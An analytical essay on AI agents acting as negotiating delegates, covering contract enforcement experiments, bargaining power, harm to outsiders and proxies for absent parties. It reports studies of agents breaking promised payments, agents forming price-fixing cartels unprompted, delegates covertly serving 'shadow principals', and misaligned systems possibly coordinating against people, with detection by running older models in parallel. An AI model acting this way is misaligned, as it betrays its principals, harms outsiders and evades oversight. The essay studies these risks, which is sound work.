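In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let AI agents negotiate contracts in a game called CT-Bench. Two agents cross a four-by-four board, using a red chip to enter each red square and a blue chip to enter each blue one. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. An agent scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the far corner, and nothing otherwise. Agents can promise to give up chips for each other's later steps, but they can break those promises when the time comes.

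There were 80 boards. On 20 of them, both agents could finish without help. On another 20, neither could, and on the remaining 40, only one could. Six models played against copies of themselves, with instructions to be selfish. The researchers compared games without contracts to games with three types of contract, which the agents negotiated before moving:

- A coded trading contract lists the squares that each agent will pay for. The game then transfers the chips automatically, and an agent that can't pay scores zero.
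- A natural-language trading contract is simply the text of the negotiation. An AI judge reads it at every turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move.
- A points contract commits an agent to hand over some of its points if it finishes, and the game deducts them automatically.

Without contracts, the agents failed to honour 32% of promised payments on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, so the result is better evidence about particular models than about AI agents in general. The table gives averages for all six models.

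| Contract | Joint score (1 = best possible) | Games in which both finished | Unequal boards on which both beat their solo scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% |
| Coded trading | 0.89 | 79% | 6% |
| Natural-language trading | 0.75 | 57% | 9% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 10% |

Coded trading contracts helped mainly by replacing promises. With them, agents made 38% fewer informal promises but still broke 29% of those that came due. When agents could swap chips on the spot, coded contracts raised the joint score only from 0.81 to 0.84. Enforcement helped most when one side had to trust the other to pay later.

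On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without contracts, 79% with coded trading contracts and 46% with natural-language ones. The judge doesn't seem to have caused the poor result with natural-language contracts. Only three of the 1,155 moves it approved were errors, though this doesn't count any moves it wrongly refused. Both kinds of contract also covered roughly 1.3 squares per agent. Each agent needed help with two, so the agents had to make further deals during the game. Agents with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many of these deals as agents with coded ones. When they turned down a trade, they cited the contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% under coded contracts. They seem to have treated a vague agreement as if it covered everything they needed.

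In a smaller test on the same boards, Wyse and colleagues paired different models. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it made only 6 of the 102 payments it had promised. It scored 51.5 on average, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. With coded trading contracts, the scores rose to 65.2 and 48.5, so enforcement helped even the model that had broken its promises. Contracts didn't help GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5, which mostly kept their promises to each other. Their combined score fell from about 132 to 120 out of a possible 140.

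On the unequal boards, coded trading contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68%, while the stronger agent's didn't change significantly. The weaker agent's gain may reflect poor bargaining by the stronger agent, so the result may be less encouraging for weaker parties than it looks. Even on these boards, 49% of the coded trading contracts had both agents pay for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to spot more profitable deals and settled for balanced ones.

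The stronger agents did exploit their position when the bargaining was simpler. In 39% of points contracts on unequal boards, only one agent was promised anything, and for the Qwen models the figure was 74%. In one game between copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger agent demanded 20 points for its help, the weaker one offered 5, and they settled on 18 with nothing in return. The stronger copy of GPT-4.1 negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the two could see each other's chips and positions, and 5.1 when they couldn't.

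The CT-Bench experiment has only two players, so it has no free riders or third parties whom a deal could harm. The models date from 2025, some are small, and most played each board only once under each type of contract. The game also enforces the contracts. It tracks every move, can always transfer chips or points, and can't be bribed. CT-Bench is therefore evidence about what AI agents do with binding contracts, but it can't show how to make contracts binding outside a game.

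### Holding a ruler to a promise

Outside a game, the enforcer may be one of the parties. Nobody can hold a ruler to a promise, for example. This is a problem for the "political Coase theorem", which the economist Daron Acemoglu examined in 2003. According to this idea, political groups would bargain their way to efficient policies whoever held power.

Suppose a ruler makes 40 a year by blocking new companies, which costs the citizens 100 a year. The citizens could offer 70 a year to have the block lifted, leaving both sides 30 better off. But a ruler who stays in power can take the 70 and then restore the block. If the ruler gives up power as part of the deal, the citizens can stop paying. The bargain fails even if negotiating takes no time or effort and everyone knows all the numbers. A deposit with a foreign bank might help, but then the agreement relies on a government that the ruler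 can't overrule.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when the ways to commit were unequally distributed and using them required a transfer of political power. So if AI could supply commitment devices, they would be valuable in politics.

Krier calls Acemoglu's problem "a tricky challenge" and offers two countermeasures. The first is transparency, because if delegates price and record everything publicly, seizing property or taking bribes will do a government more political damage. The second is to automate much of the oversight of government, with AI systems that audit spending, settle disputes and watch for corruption or for regulators who serve the industry they regulate.

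These measures would mostly improve observation and judgment. They would make it obvious that the ruler had broken the promise, but someone would still have to impose the consequence. In a working democracy, voters, courts and officials can do that, and better evidence would help them. It would help much less in the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear, where the state no longer needs its citizens, because citizens could do little about a broken promise even if they saw it.

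A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute's site also objected that people with more powerful agents could deceive the payment system and, if regulators came after them, bribe the official in charge. The reader added that AI agents might differ in intelligence much more than people do, which would favour the rich. A company that owes a $5m penalty would have an incentive to pay any bribe below $5m to escape it, and few inspectors earn close to that much.

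The people who run automated auditors might take bribes, and a delegate more capable than the auditor might be able to fool it without bribing anyone. Cheating would be harder with several independent auditors. If any one of five could report a breach, a company that broke an agreement would have to fool or corrupt them all. But if each auditor wrongly accused one honest party in twenty, independently of the others, more than one honest party in five would be accused by at least one of them. Public enforcers would also need AI about as capable as the delegates they police, and they might have to rent it from the companies that supply those delegates.

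## How unequal bargaining power affects the terms

Reliable enforcement doesn't make an agreement fair. What each party gets depends on how well it would do without a deal, how skilfully its delegate negotiates, and whether the people on its side can act together. AI could change all three, but a better delegate directly improves only the negotiation.

### What a party can do without the deal

Economists often predict the terms of a deal with a formula that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Suppose two parties can share a total of *S* if they agree. Without an agreement, one of them would get *d* and the other *e*. The formula gives each party its outside option and then divides what remains, so the first party receives

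*x* = *d* + *α*(*S* − *d* − *e*).

The bargaining weight *α* lies between 0 and 1. Nash's original version sets it at one half, and later versions let it vary to represent differences in patience or skill. (The resulting split is the one that makes (*x* − *d*)^*α* × (*S* − *x* − *e*)^(1 − *α*) as large as possible.)

Suppose a worker and a firm can produce 100 together, and each can get 20 without the other. A deal adds 60 to what they could get separately. If their delegates are equally skilled, they split this gain evenly, and each side gets 20 + 30 = 50. If AI then lets the firm produce 70 without the worker, a deal adds only 10. The worker now gets 20 + 5 = 25, even though the worker's delegate is as good as before.

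| Worker's delegate | Firm's outside option is 20 | Firm's outside option is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (weight 0.2) | 32 | 22 |
| As skilled as the firm's (0.5) | 50 | 25 |
| Wins everything there is to win (1) | 80 | 30 |

Before the firm automated, replacing a poor delegate with one as skilled as the firm's would have earned the worker another 18, but afterwards it earns them only 3. Even a perfect delegate now gets the worker 30, less than the 32 the poor one got before, because the worker has less leverage when the firm depends less on their labor.

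The worker's outside option may fall too, because other firms are automating. If it drops to 5, a worker whose delegate is as skilled as the firm's gets 17.5. If the worker's option stays at 20 but the firm can produce more than 80 without the worker, no deal can leave both better off. Kulveit and colleagues fear this loss of leverage, which happens even if nobody negotiates badly.

Raising the worker's outside option would help more. If savings, a public income or a legal claim gave the worker 28 without the job instead of 20, they would get 29 from the automated firm, a gain of 4. This is one reason it matters so much who sets the starting rights.

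### Companies and states get delegates too

In a 2025 post on AI representatives, Jan Kulveit first asks whether companies and states would have them too. If only individuals had them, people would be in a stronger position. But Kulveit finds it strange to expect AI systems that faithfully serve each citizen and none that serve the AI companies or the government. He still thinks representatives would help people somewhat, but he doesn't think they would solve the problem.

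Big companies already have better lawyers than individuals, but Kulveit thinks their advantage would grow, rather than stay the same, if everybody had a delegate. Today companies and individuals both do their thinking with human brains, so someone in a dispute with a large company is often up against the best person working there, and may outsmart that person. Once the thinking runs on computers, the company can buy far more of it than an individual can. Kulveit would expect a cheap model to lose to an expensive one that is run for much longer.

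Companies also have trouble coordinating internally, because information gets lost between departments and decisions wait for meetings. AI systems that all serve the same company could share everything they know and follow one strategy, while the delegates of a million individuals would serve people who want different things. So even if nobody could buy a cleverer delegate than anyone else, Kulveit expects companies to gain from having many that work together.

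In a forum comment, *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, Kulveit asks supporters to explain why "the resulting equilibria" would be "pro-human" if the representatives' cognitive power is unequal. This is a fair demand, but his own answer is also a guess. He writes that nobody has a proper theory of how differences in cognitive power affect which deals are reachable. His research group tried to study the question experimentally but had to stop almost entirely for lack of money.

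The Nash formula suggests that unequal skill can do only limited damage, because the worker's delegate can refuse anything worse than the outside option of 20, however clever the firm's delegate is. That protection fails if the weaker delegate can't recognize a bad deal. It also fails if the stronger party can make refusal worse for the weaker one, which it can do by making deals with other people.

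### One owner and ten residents

Suppose a plant would be worth 50 to its owner and would harm each of ten residents by 10, or 100 in total. The owner needs the consent of any six residents. The owner's delegate approaches all ten separately and offers each 1, payable if the plant opens.

A resident who expects six others to sign knows that the plant will open anyway. The resident would end up at −10 by refusing and −9 by signing, so a faithful delegate recommends signing. If everyone expects this, all ten sign for a total payment of 10. The owner gains 40 and the residents lose 90, although they would have lost nothing if they had all refused.

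The trick depends on asking more people than necessary. If the owner approached only six, each would know that the plant depended on them and would want at least 10, so the owner would have to pay at least 60 for a plant worth 50. If the owner also approaches a seventh, no single person can block the plant by refusing.

Segal (1997) analysed this pattern in general in *Contracting with Externalities*. One of his examples is a monopolist who pays customers to sign exclusive contracts. Each signature makes a cheaper rival less likely to enter the market, which also hurts customers who refuse to sign. Customers may therefore all sign even though they would all be better off if nobody did, in which case banning the contracts would help them all.

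Segal's main result assumes that people expect each other to sign, which is what the strong party wants. The ten residents could also all refuse, and then nobody would gain by signing alone. In an appendix, Segal considers cases in which people become more willing to sign as others do, and lets them coordinate without binding promises. Coordination reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it, because the strong party can pay a few people enough that they sign regardless of what the rest do.

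The same tactic works in the residents' case if the plant is worth 70. The owner can offer six residents 10.50 each, which costs 63 and leaves a profit of 7. Each of the six comes out 0.50 ahead, so talking gives them no reason to refuse. The other four lose 10 each and receive nothing.

Better contracts can leave the residents worse off. Segal shows that a strong party who can make each person's deal depend on everyone else's answer will choose the efficient outcome and threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest available punishment. In the original example, where the plant is worth 50, the owner could offer to leave it unbuilt if every resident pays 9. If anyone refused, the others' signatures would count as consent to the plant. A resident who expects the other nine to sign pays 9 to avoid losing 10. The owner therefore collects 90 for not building a harmful plant.

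Segal considers such schemes unrealistic in large groups, where some messages always get lost and the strong party may not know exactly how many people there are. He proves that with enough such noise, the best scheme for the strong party leaves the vast majority of people with no real influence on the outcome. Reliable software would lose fewer messages, which would help the owner here.

A binding coalition would protect the residents from all of these offers. Suppose their delegates agree, before the owner arrives, that none will consent unless all accept the price. Together they would want at least 100, which the owner won't pay for a plant worth 50 or 70, so it stays unbuilt. If the plant were worth 150, it should be built, and a coalition whose delegate was as skilled as the owner's would receive 125. Each resident would gain 2.50 instead of losing 9.

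Free riding is also less of a problem here than in the pact to abstain. When the plant is worth 50, a coalition of four is enough, because the owner then needs all of the other six and each of them can demand 10. If one of the four left, the owner could again make the seven residents outside the coalition compete with one another, and whoever left would end up with −9 instead of 0.

This is good evidence for Krier's side of the argument. Besides saving on legal fees, his "digital union" of residents would take away the owner's power to make each resident's refusal pointless, and cheap negotiation makes it possible to form the union in time. Timing matters because the owner also has a delegate, which could send offers that expire after a second. A law letting people withdraw their consent within a month, for instance, would give them a chance to form a coalition after the offers had gone out.

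### When a strong model meets a weak one

Kulveit's guess about cheap and expensive models is easier to test. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real cars, houses and electronics. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget, and the seller's agent also knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. The discount fell to 3.0% when GPT-3.5 replaced R1 as the buyer, and rose to 17.4% when GPT-3.5 replaced R1 as the seller.

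Buyers with weak agents paid 1% to 2% more than when the agents were evenly matched, while sellers with weak agents received 7% to 14% less. The sellers' costs didn't change, so their profits fell by a larger percentage. The same pattern in wages would be bad for workers, who sell their labour, but it may not carry over because wages rarely start from a published retail price.

The weak models also made mistakes that had little to do with their opponents' skill. Qwen2.5-7B went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 3% or less for the strongest models. Some buyers' agents disclosed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price.

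These models are now old, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer ones to trade real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

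For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so tougher instructions didn't measurably make up for a weaker model.

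They didn't seem to notice the difference, either. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. But this was a friendly test among colleagues trading things like ping-pong balls, and a company trying to maximize its profit might press a weak agent harder.

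In a larger test, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer who had private information about demand. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same provider, the stronger model got a larger share of the gains. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, for example, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9% and a GPT-5-mini buyer took 35.2%. Across providers, this advantage was unreliable. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to the other companies' best models, while Google's best model kept 48%.

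The agents' instructions about patience had a much larger effect than the models they ran on. Patience accounted for 90% of the differences in the split that Liang and Xu's design could explain. Principals could choose this setting without penalty, however much a delay would actually hurt them. That might help a poor principal who needs the money this week, because their agent could still bargain as if it had all year. But in the experiment, each agent knew how patient the other was. A real opponent might not believe that the poor principal's agent was patient, or might make their own agent even more patient.

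Models may also be missing chances to exploit one another. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents often work out early what the other side wants but don't reliably use it to get better terms. When only one side had information about the other, the informed side often gave away more for less in return. The balanced contracts on CT-Bench's unequal boards may be another example. This may not last, because companies have an obvious reason to train models to take these chances.

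*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) hints at what a tougher opponent might do. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of humans captured 59% of the possible gains and groups of language models 62%. The language models made cautious, generous offers that the others usually accepted. Programs written specially for the game made selfish offers that often failed, but they still did best overall. Each kind of player played only against its own kind, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a generous model faces a selfish program.

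Negotiating through an AI delegate may itself lead to worse offers. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players offered about 3.2 points to opponents labelled human and about 2.5 to opponents labelled AI. The gap was similar when the label presented the AI as a delegate. If a company can afford to have a human speak for its AI and its customers can't, the customers could get worse offers for that reason alone.

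Weaker parties can still end up better off than they started. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which half of the customers received an AI assistant that could cancel a hidden extra charge. The assistants saved them $13.70 a day when sellers didn't react, and $8.70 once sellers adjusted their prices. Customers without assistants paid about the same as before, although a simpler model had predicted they would pay $3.60 more. Much of the lasting benefit came from the assistants making sure that people booked a car at all, which sellers had no reason to oppose. Language models played everyone in this market, so the results are weak evidence about real customers.

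### Delegates that also serve somebody else

In the cases discussed so far, every delegate has been faithful to its principal. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, doubt that ordinary users will get faithful ones. An agent may also serve the interests of developers, platforms and advertisers, which they call "shadow principals". When agents do the browsing, website advertisements lose their audience, and Stocker and Lehr expect companies to spend some of their advertising money on influencing the agents instead.

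Suppose the same provider supplies delegates to the worker and to the firm that hasn't yet automated, and the firm is by far the bigger customer. If the provider makes the worker's delegate bargain slightly less hard, so that its bargaining weight is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the worker gets 44 instead of 50. The worker sees a signed contract for 44, well above the outside option of 20, and cannot tell that 50 was available.

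Krier relies on competition to prevent this. He expects switching agents to be almost effortless, so that users quickly identify and abandon "parasitic agents". *Project Deal* suggests that such agents are hard to identify. Its participants compared the results of all four runs side by side and still mostly failed to notice which agent had served them worse, whereas an ordinary user sees only one result. Switching may also be hard. Stocker and Lehr point out that memory and personalization can lock customers in, and an agent that has spent a year learning its principal's preferences is hard to replace unless the principal can transfer that record to another agent.

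Independent testers could help show how agents bargain by running many of them through the same negotiation, as Zhu and colleagues did, and publishing the results. Stocker and Lehr also want better ways to measure this. They expect agents' divided loyalty to hurt users who take what a provider offers more than those with the money and technical skill to build or customize their own agents.

A platform can also weaken a faithful delegate by blocking its access. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user who wants an AI agent to operate an account that the user is already allowed to operate by hand. Suppose setting up the agent for a particular platform costs 25 and the agent then produces a benefit of 40. A platform that can block the agent can wait until the user has spent the 25 and then demand half of the 40. The user would be left with 20, less than the 25 already spent, so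 a user who foresees this never sets up the agent.

An unlimited right to use agents would solve that problem but create others, since agents can overload a service or expose other people's data. Zhang and Xu propose certification. A platform couldn't turn away an agent merely for being automated if the agent met set standards, such as keeping auditable records and stopping when its user says so. Whoever wrote the standards would hold some of the power the platform had before.

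Still, platforms already have a great deal of power over their users. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing inequalities, and argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of platforms. A customer whose agent can compare every shop at once has a better outside option than a customer who has to rely on a single shop's search page.

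### Cheaper delegates, vouchers and growth

Krier expects unequal delegates to be mostly a short-run problem. He thinks that as AI gets cheaper, a billionaire's representation will be no better than anyone else's, as with phones. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. The number of agents matters as well as their quality, since a company can run thousands at once. But they note that adding more agents of the same kind can bring sharply diminishing returns, and that a cheap agent may be good enough for most everyday tasks.

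Liang and Xu's results suggest that ensuring everyone has at least a mid-range model would prevent nearly all of the worst losses. In their experiment, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best models.

For people who can't afford even that, Krier proposes publicly funded delegates, modelled on public defenders, or vouchers like the ones Swedish families use to choose a school. He would make this support generous for voting, healthcare and education, but not for disputes over garage parking. Alternatively, everyone could receive an allowance of computing power to use as they liked, so the government wouldn't have to decide which negotiations matter. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions another proposal, to certify agents' abilities so that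 people can have their agents deal only with similarly capable ones. This would work better between neighbours than against a large employer, which could decline to negotiate on those terms.

In the Nash example, a voucher that raises the worker's bargaining weight from 0.2 to 0.5 is worth 18 while the firm still needs the worker, and 3 once it mostly doesn't. Vouchers are therefore most useful if they arrive early, while people still have something to bargain with and could use it to secure lasting rights. Greenblatt attached a similar condition to his own proposal. Kulveit concludes that people will need more than delegates, namely something like a state that is itself aligned with empowering its citizens. (He has a separate objection, about where people's preferences come from.)

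Ammann accepts that bargaining tends to make the rich richer but thinks growth might make this tolerable. Suppose Alice starts with 2 and Bob with 1, and everything doubles each year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but Bob has what Alice had a year earlier. Similarly, if the total and both outside options doubled after the firm automated, the worker would get 50, the same as before automation, though the firm would get 150.

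Ammann makes this conditional on everyone being securely on such a path, which is hard to achieve. If Alice's wealth doubles each year while Bob's grows by only 50%, she has about 36 times as much as he does after ten years. The worker's outside option might not grow at all if it depends on other people wanting to hire them.

Growth also does little for people who want something that nobody can make more of. Bob may be happy to get the same kind of medicine or house as Alice a year after she does. But if they both want the only forest in the area, and Alice wants to cut it down, she can outbid him every year.

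## People and interests that no negotiation includes

An agreement can benefit everyone who signs it and still do more harm than good. Suppose two firms would gain a total of 30 from a deal that would make 100 outsiders lose 1 each. Both firms' delegates faithfully recommend signing, and neither has any reason to count the outsiders' combined loss of 100.

Suppose a deal between firms would earn them 30 in total, while each of 100 outsiders would lose 1. To contest the deal, an outsider would have to notice it, take advice and lodge an objection. If that costs more than 1, nobody objects. Suppose AI delegates cut the cost to 0.01. If the outsiders have a legal right to stop the deal, they will want at least 100 in total to allow it. The firms won't pay that for a gain of 30, so the deal is off and the outsiders have spent 1 in total. If the outsiders have no such right, they can contribute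 0.31 each and pay the firms 31 to drop the deal, provided that not too many of them free-ride. Each outsider then loses 0.32, including the cost of contesting the deal, instead of 1.

The strongest case for AI delegates is that easier bargaining should mostly help large groups whose members each lose a little, since two firms can usually negotiate already. Krier gives the example of people whose rents rise because homeowners elsewhere block new buildings. In another of his examples, a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party has to make an open offer to every person who would lose access.

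### When objecting costs almost nothing

Objecting to a planning application has already become much cheaper in Britain. eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* describes Objector, a service that scans applications for problems and writes a legally styled objection for £45. This used to take expertise or expensive legal advice. The journalist Dan Peters reports that one AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester.

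An official who spent 15 minutes reading each objection would need almost 400 hours to read 1,588 of them. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that modern states limit demand by making many procedures hard to use, often deliberately, and that AI removes this protection. Freedman points to twelve government services around the world where applications or complaints have surged, though AI may not be the only cause.

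*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) separates growth in the number of requests from growth in their complexity, because limiting how many requests people can send is unlikely to help with complexity. A fee might deter both. But a fee of 2 would bring back the original problem, since no outsider would pay 2 to save 1. The 100 outsiders could avoid this by filing a single objection and paying 0.02 each. So delegates that can organise a group may be more useful than delegates that write letters. They could also tell the council how much the group stands to lose, which 1,588 separate demands for a refusal don't reveal.

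### Outsiders who could speak for themselves

Some outsiders are missing from a negotiation only because they have no delegate. On Krier's street, residents' delegates quote a price to passing trucks. If nobody on the next street has a delegate, the trucks' delegates may treat the missing price as zero and send every truck that way. Until everybody has a delegate, easier bargaining can move harm onto those who don't. A reader on the Cosmos Institute's site called Krier's world a "nightmare for someone under the API", which roughly means someone who takes orders from software instead of giving them. Krier's publicly funded delegates would help. The local council might help sooner by setting a default price on behalf of every household that hadn't named its own.

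Other people have a delegate but don't know that a deal affects them. A delegate can read every public notice and warn its principal, so easier bargaining helps these people a lot if a notice exists. Two firms negotiating through a confidential mediator don't issue one. The law could require parties to publish agreements that might harm others, or let outsiders claim damages later. If the two firms think there is more than a 30% chance of having to pay the full 100 in damages, their gain of 30 no longer makes the deal worthwhile. Neither rule helps with harm that nobody has discovered yet, such as harm from a chemical that everyone believes is safe.

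People with no legal right to object can still pay to prevent a harm, but paying encourages others to threaten the same harm. Once the 100 outsiders have paid two firms 31 to drop a deal, other pairs of firms can propose similar deals and ask for the same payment. After paying four pairs, each outsider has spent 1.24, more than the first deal would have cost them. Some of the pairs may never have meant to go ahead with their deals.

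A right to stop such deals would protect those who lose from them, but not every loss justifies a veto. A baker loses customers when a better bakery opens across the road, but if shop owners could veto new competitors, few new shops would open. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, companies lose sales when a rival lays off its workers, and no law entitles them to those sales either. Delegates can't settle by bargaining whether these companies should have a claim, because the answer determines who has to pay whom. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that lower transaction costs "do not guarantee valuable ends", and that a frictionless market can still omit ecological harm. It proposes that democratic institutions set the rights and minimum standards within which markets operate.

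People in other countries often have no right they can enforce. If a factory across the border pollutes their river, delegates could overcome the distance and the language barrier, but the residents would still have to pay the factory to stop, like Coase's neighbour without a right to clean air. Their governments would have to negotiate a treaty to give them a right to clean water that the factory's country will enforce. Krier hopes that agents might one day help with disputes between states too, but he doesn't explain how.

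### Proxies for future people and animals

Future people and animals cannot take part in a negotiation, however easy bargaining becomes. Somebody would have to appoint a delegate for them, and they couldn't tell it what they want.

*Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives that deliberate for people, requires that people write their own input and can inspect and correct what an agent says in their name. A proxy for future people can't meet either condition. Critics could publish the proxy's reasoning, and a court could dismiss it for ignoring evidence, but the critics and the court would also be guessing what future people will want. Letting the current government appoint the proxy would also be risky, because today's voters often gain from ignoring the future.

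Even a weak proxy may have some influence. In a laboratory experiment in Japan, groups of three students made decisions one after another. Each group could take a larger sum, which reduced what the next group could choose from by 900 yen, or take 900 yen less and leave the next group's options alone. Only 28% of the groups took the smaller sum, but 60% did when one member had to speak for the later groups. That member had no veto, had nothing to offer and shared in whatever the group took, so the others must have been persuaded by what they heard. Delegates that negotiate from a stored profile of their principals' preferences might not be open to such persuasion, unless they passed the arguments on to their principals. The students also knew that the later groups would want more money, while a proxy would find it much harder to know what people living in 2150 will want.

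A proxy with nothing to trade can plead but not bargain. Future people have no money today, but a government could borrow 40, pay a factory to stop poisoning a river, and leave them the debt and the clean river. If the clean river is worth 100 to them, they gain. But they can't refuse the debt, so the government could also borrow 150 for the same purpose, which would benefit the factory more and leave future people worse off.

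The startup Tehanu has tried a proxy for animals. According to Gilman and Rusagara (2024), a family of mountain gorillas in Rwanda received a digital identity and wallet in August 2024, with Tehanu as the trustee. ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts* explains that the money comes from existing conservation funds and that an AI system decides how to spend it. It might, for instance, pay local people to plant trees. The gorillas have money only because donors already cared about them, so a species that donors ignore would have none. Gilman and Rusagara write that the approach lets animals "express simple preferences", but ExplorersWeb stresses that the animals take no part in the decisions and doubts that a language model is qualified to make them. Researchers could at least observe whether the gorillas use what the money pays for.

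A legal right would give the proxy more leverage than donations do, because the proxy could then refuse to sell. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains that the law usually denies animals legal agency because they can't bear duties, deliberate or pursue a claim. But the formal concept of legal personhood doesn't exclude them, and some jurisdictions grant them limited standing. If the proxy could sell the gorillas' forest, someone would still have to judge what price was high enough. A ban on selling would make the forest a protected area and leave little to negotiate.

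Ordinary delegates could also consider absent parties before they sign anything. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) tests this idea by instructing a model to list everyone involved and simulate a negotiation among them. This takes little effort, but anyone the model leaves off the list stays excluded. A delegate that works only for its principal would also have no reason to follow the result when doing so would disadvantage its principal. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions. It also cites earlier work in which models tended to justify harm to farmed animals but not to other animals. A model might therefore represent chickens less well than gorillas.

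### Deals that work by harming outsiders

Harm to outsiders was a side effect in the cases so far, but it is the source of a cartel's profit, because the sellers gain by making their customers pay more.

AI agents can form cartels without being told to. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulations in which price-setting agents could talk to one another. In one run, prices rose step by step as an agent tried a higher price and the other two followed. In another, the agents agreed at the start to fix prices. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports an experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could exchange messages. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. The survey also concludes that reading agents' written reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion,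 partly because the model that reasoned most faithfully still kept prices above the competitive level.

High prices don't prove there is a cartel, though. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that agents may charge too much because they misread the market, which calls for a different remedy. In a real cartel, members punish any member who undercuts the rest. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that this punishment is harder when some agents have worse market data, because those agents can't reliably detect cheating and so can't credibly threaten to punish it.

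But a confidential AI auditor would solve that problem for a cartel, just as it would for a pact to limit pollution. Cartels also have trouble holding members to their promises because courts won't enforce illegal contracts, but automated escrow doesn't need a court. So price-fixers could gain more from these tools than honest businesses, which can already sue.

Forethought worries that AI coordination tools could help crime rings and coup plotters as well as price-fixers, and a reader of its newsletter warned of "highly efficient collusion". Forethought replies that better coordination could also help the rest of society resist such groups. It expects people to develop these tools anyway, and thinks some versions, such as transparent help with group decisions, would be hard to misuse.

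The first part of this reply depends on who currently finds it too costly to coordinate. Forethought notes that small groups with clear interests can often recognise and act on them more easily than others can. If the two firms could already arrange their deal for 5, cheaper negotiation changes little for them and lets the 100 outsiders respond. But if secrecy and mistrust had raised that cost to 40, the firms would not have made the deal for a gain of 30. Cheap confidential negotiation would then make the deal worthwhile, and the outsiders would have to discover and fight a harm they would not otherwise have faced.

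Coups seem to belong to the second kind. Plotters need many officers to join them, and any officer they approach may report them. Software that let officers secretly promise to join if enough others did would remove much of that danger. Citizens could use the same kind of conditional promise to commit to a general strike if the army tried to seize power, and there are far more citizens than officers. But they would have to organise before they knew of any plot, while the plotters could choose when to act.

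AI systems might also coordinate against people. One reader of Forethought's sketches feared that clever, misaligned systems would find it easy to work with simpler, obedient ones once AI delegates were handling much of the economy. A co-author was more worried about people tampering with the tools, because effective scheming would take much more capable models than the tools need, but suggested running older, cheaper models in parallel and investigating any discrepancies. Models have become more capable since that exchange, so this check now matters more than the co-author's reassurance about scheming. The check would catch a delegate that quietly accepted bad terms if the older model was good enough to recognise them.

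Delegates may also favour one another without conspiring. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that Claude and Gemini show more concern for models from their own family than for other models. If a lender's agent gave less credit to GPT agents than to Claude agents, the customers behind the GPT agents would be worse off because of their choice of software. Neither the lender nor its customers would have asked for this.

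### Risks that no payment can cover

Some harms are too large for any bargain to cover, even when everyone is willing to negotiate. Suppose a laboratory's work carries a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of releasing a disease that would kill ten million people, an average of 1,000 deaths a year. The laboratory could offer to compensate the victims, but it could never pay for ten million deaths or put enough money in escrow beforehand, and the people killed could not receive the money.

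Someone who wants to release a disease on purpose won't try to negotiate. Krier concedes that such a person is "not a market participant to be bargained with" and that his system can do little to stop them. A delegate that obeyed the law would refuse to help buy the materials, but an attacker could use software without that restriction. Krier therefore leaves catastrophic risks to the state, which would have to prohibit some actions no matter what anyone was willing to pay. He expects the technology behind AI delegates to help the state do this by letting it coordinate its own work faster.

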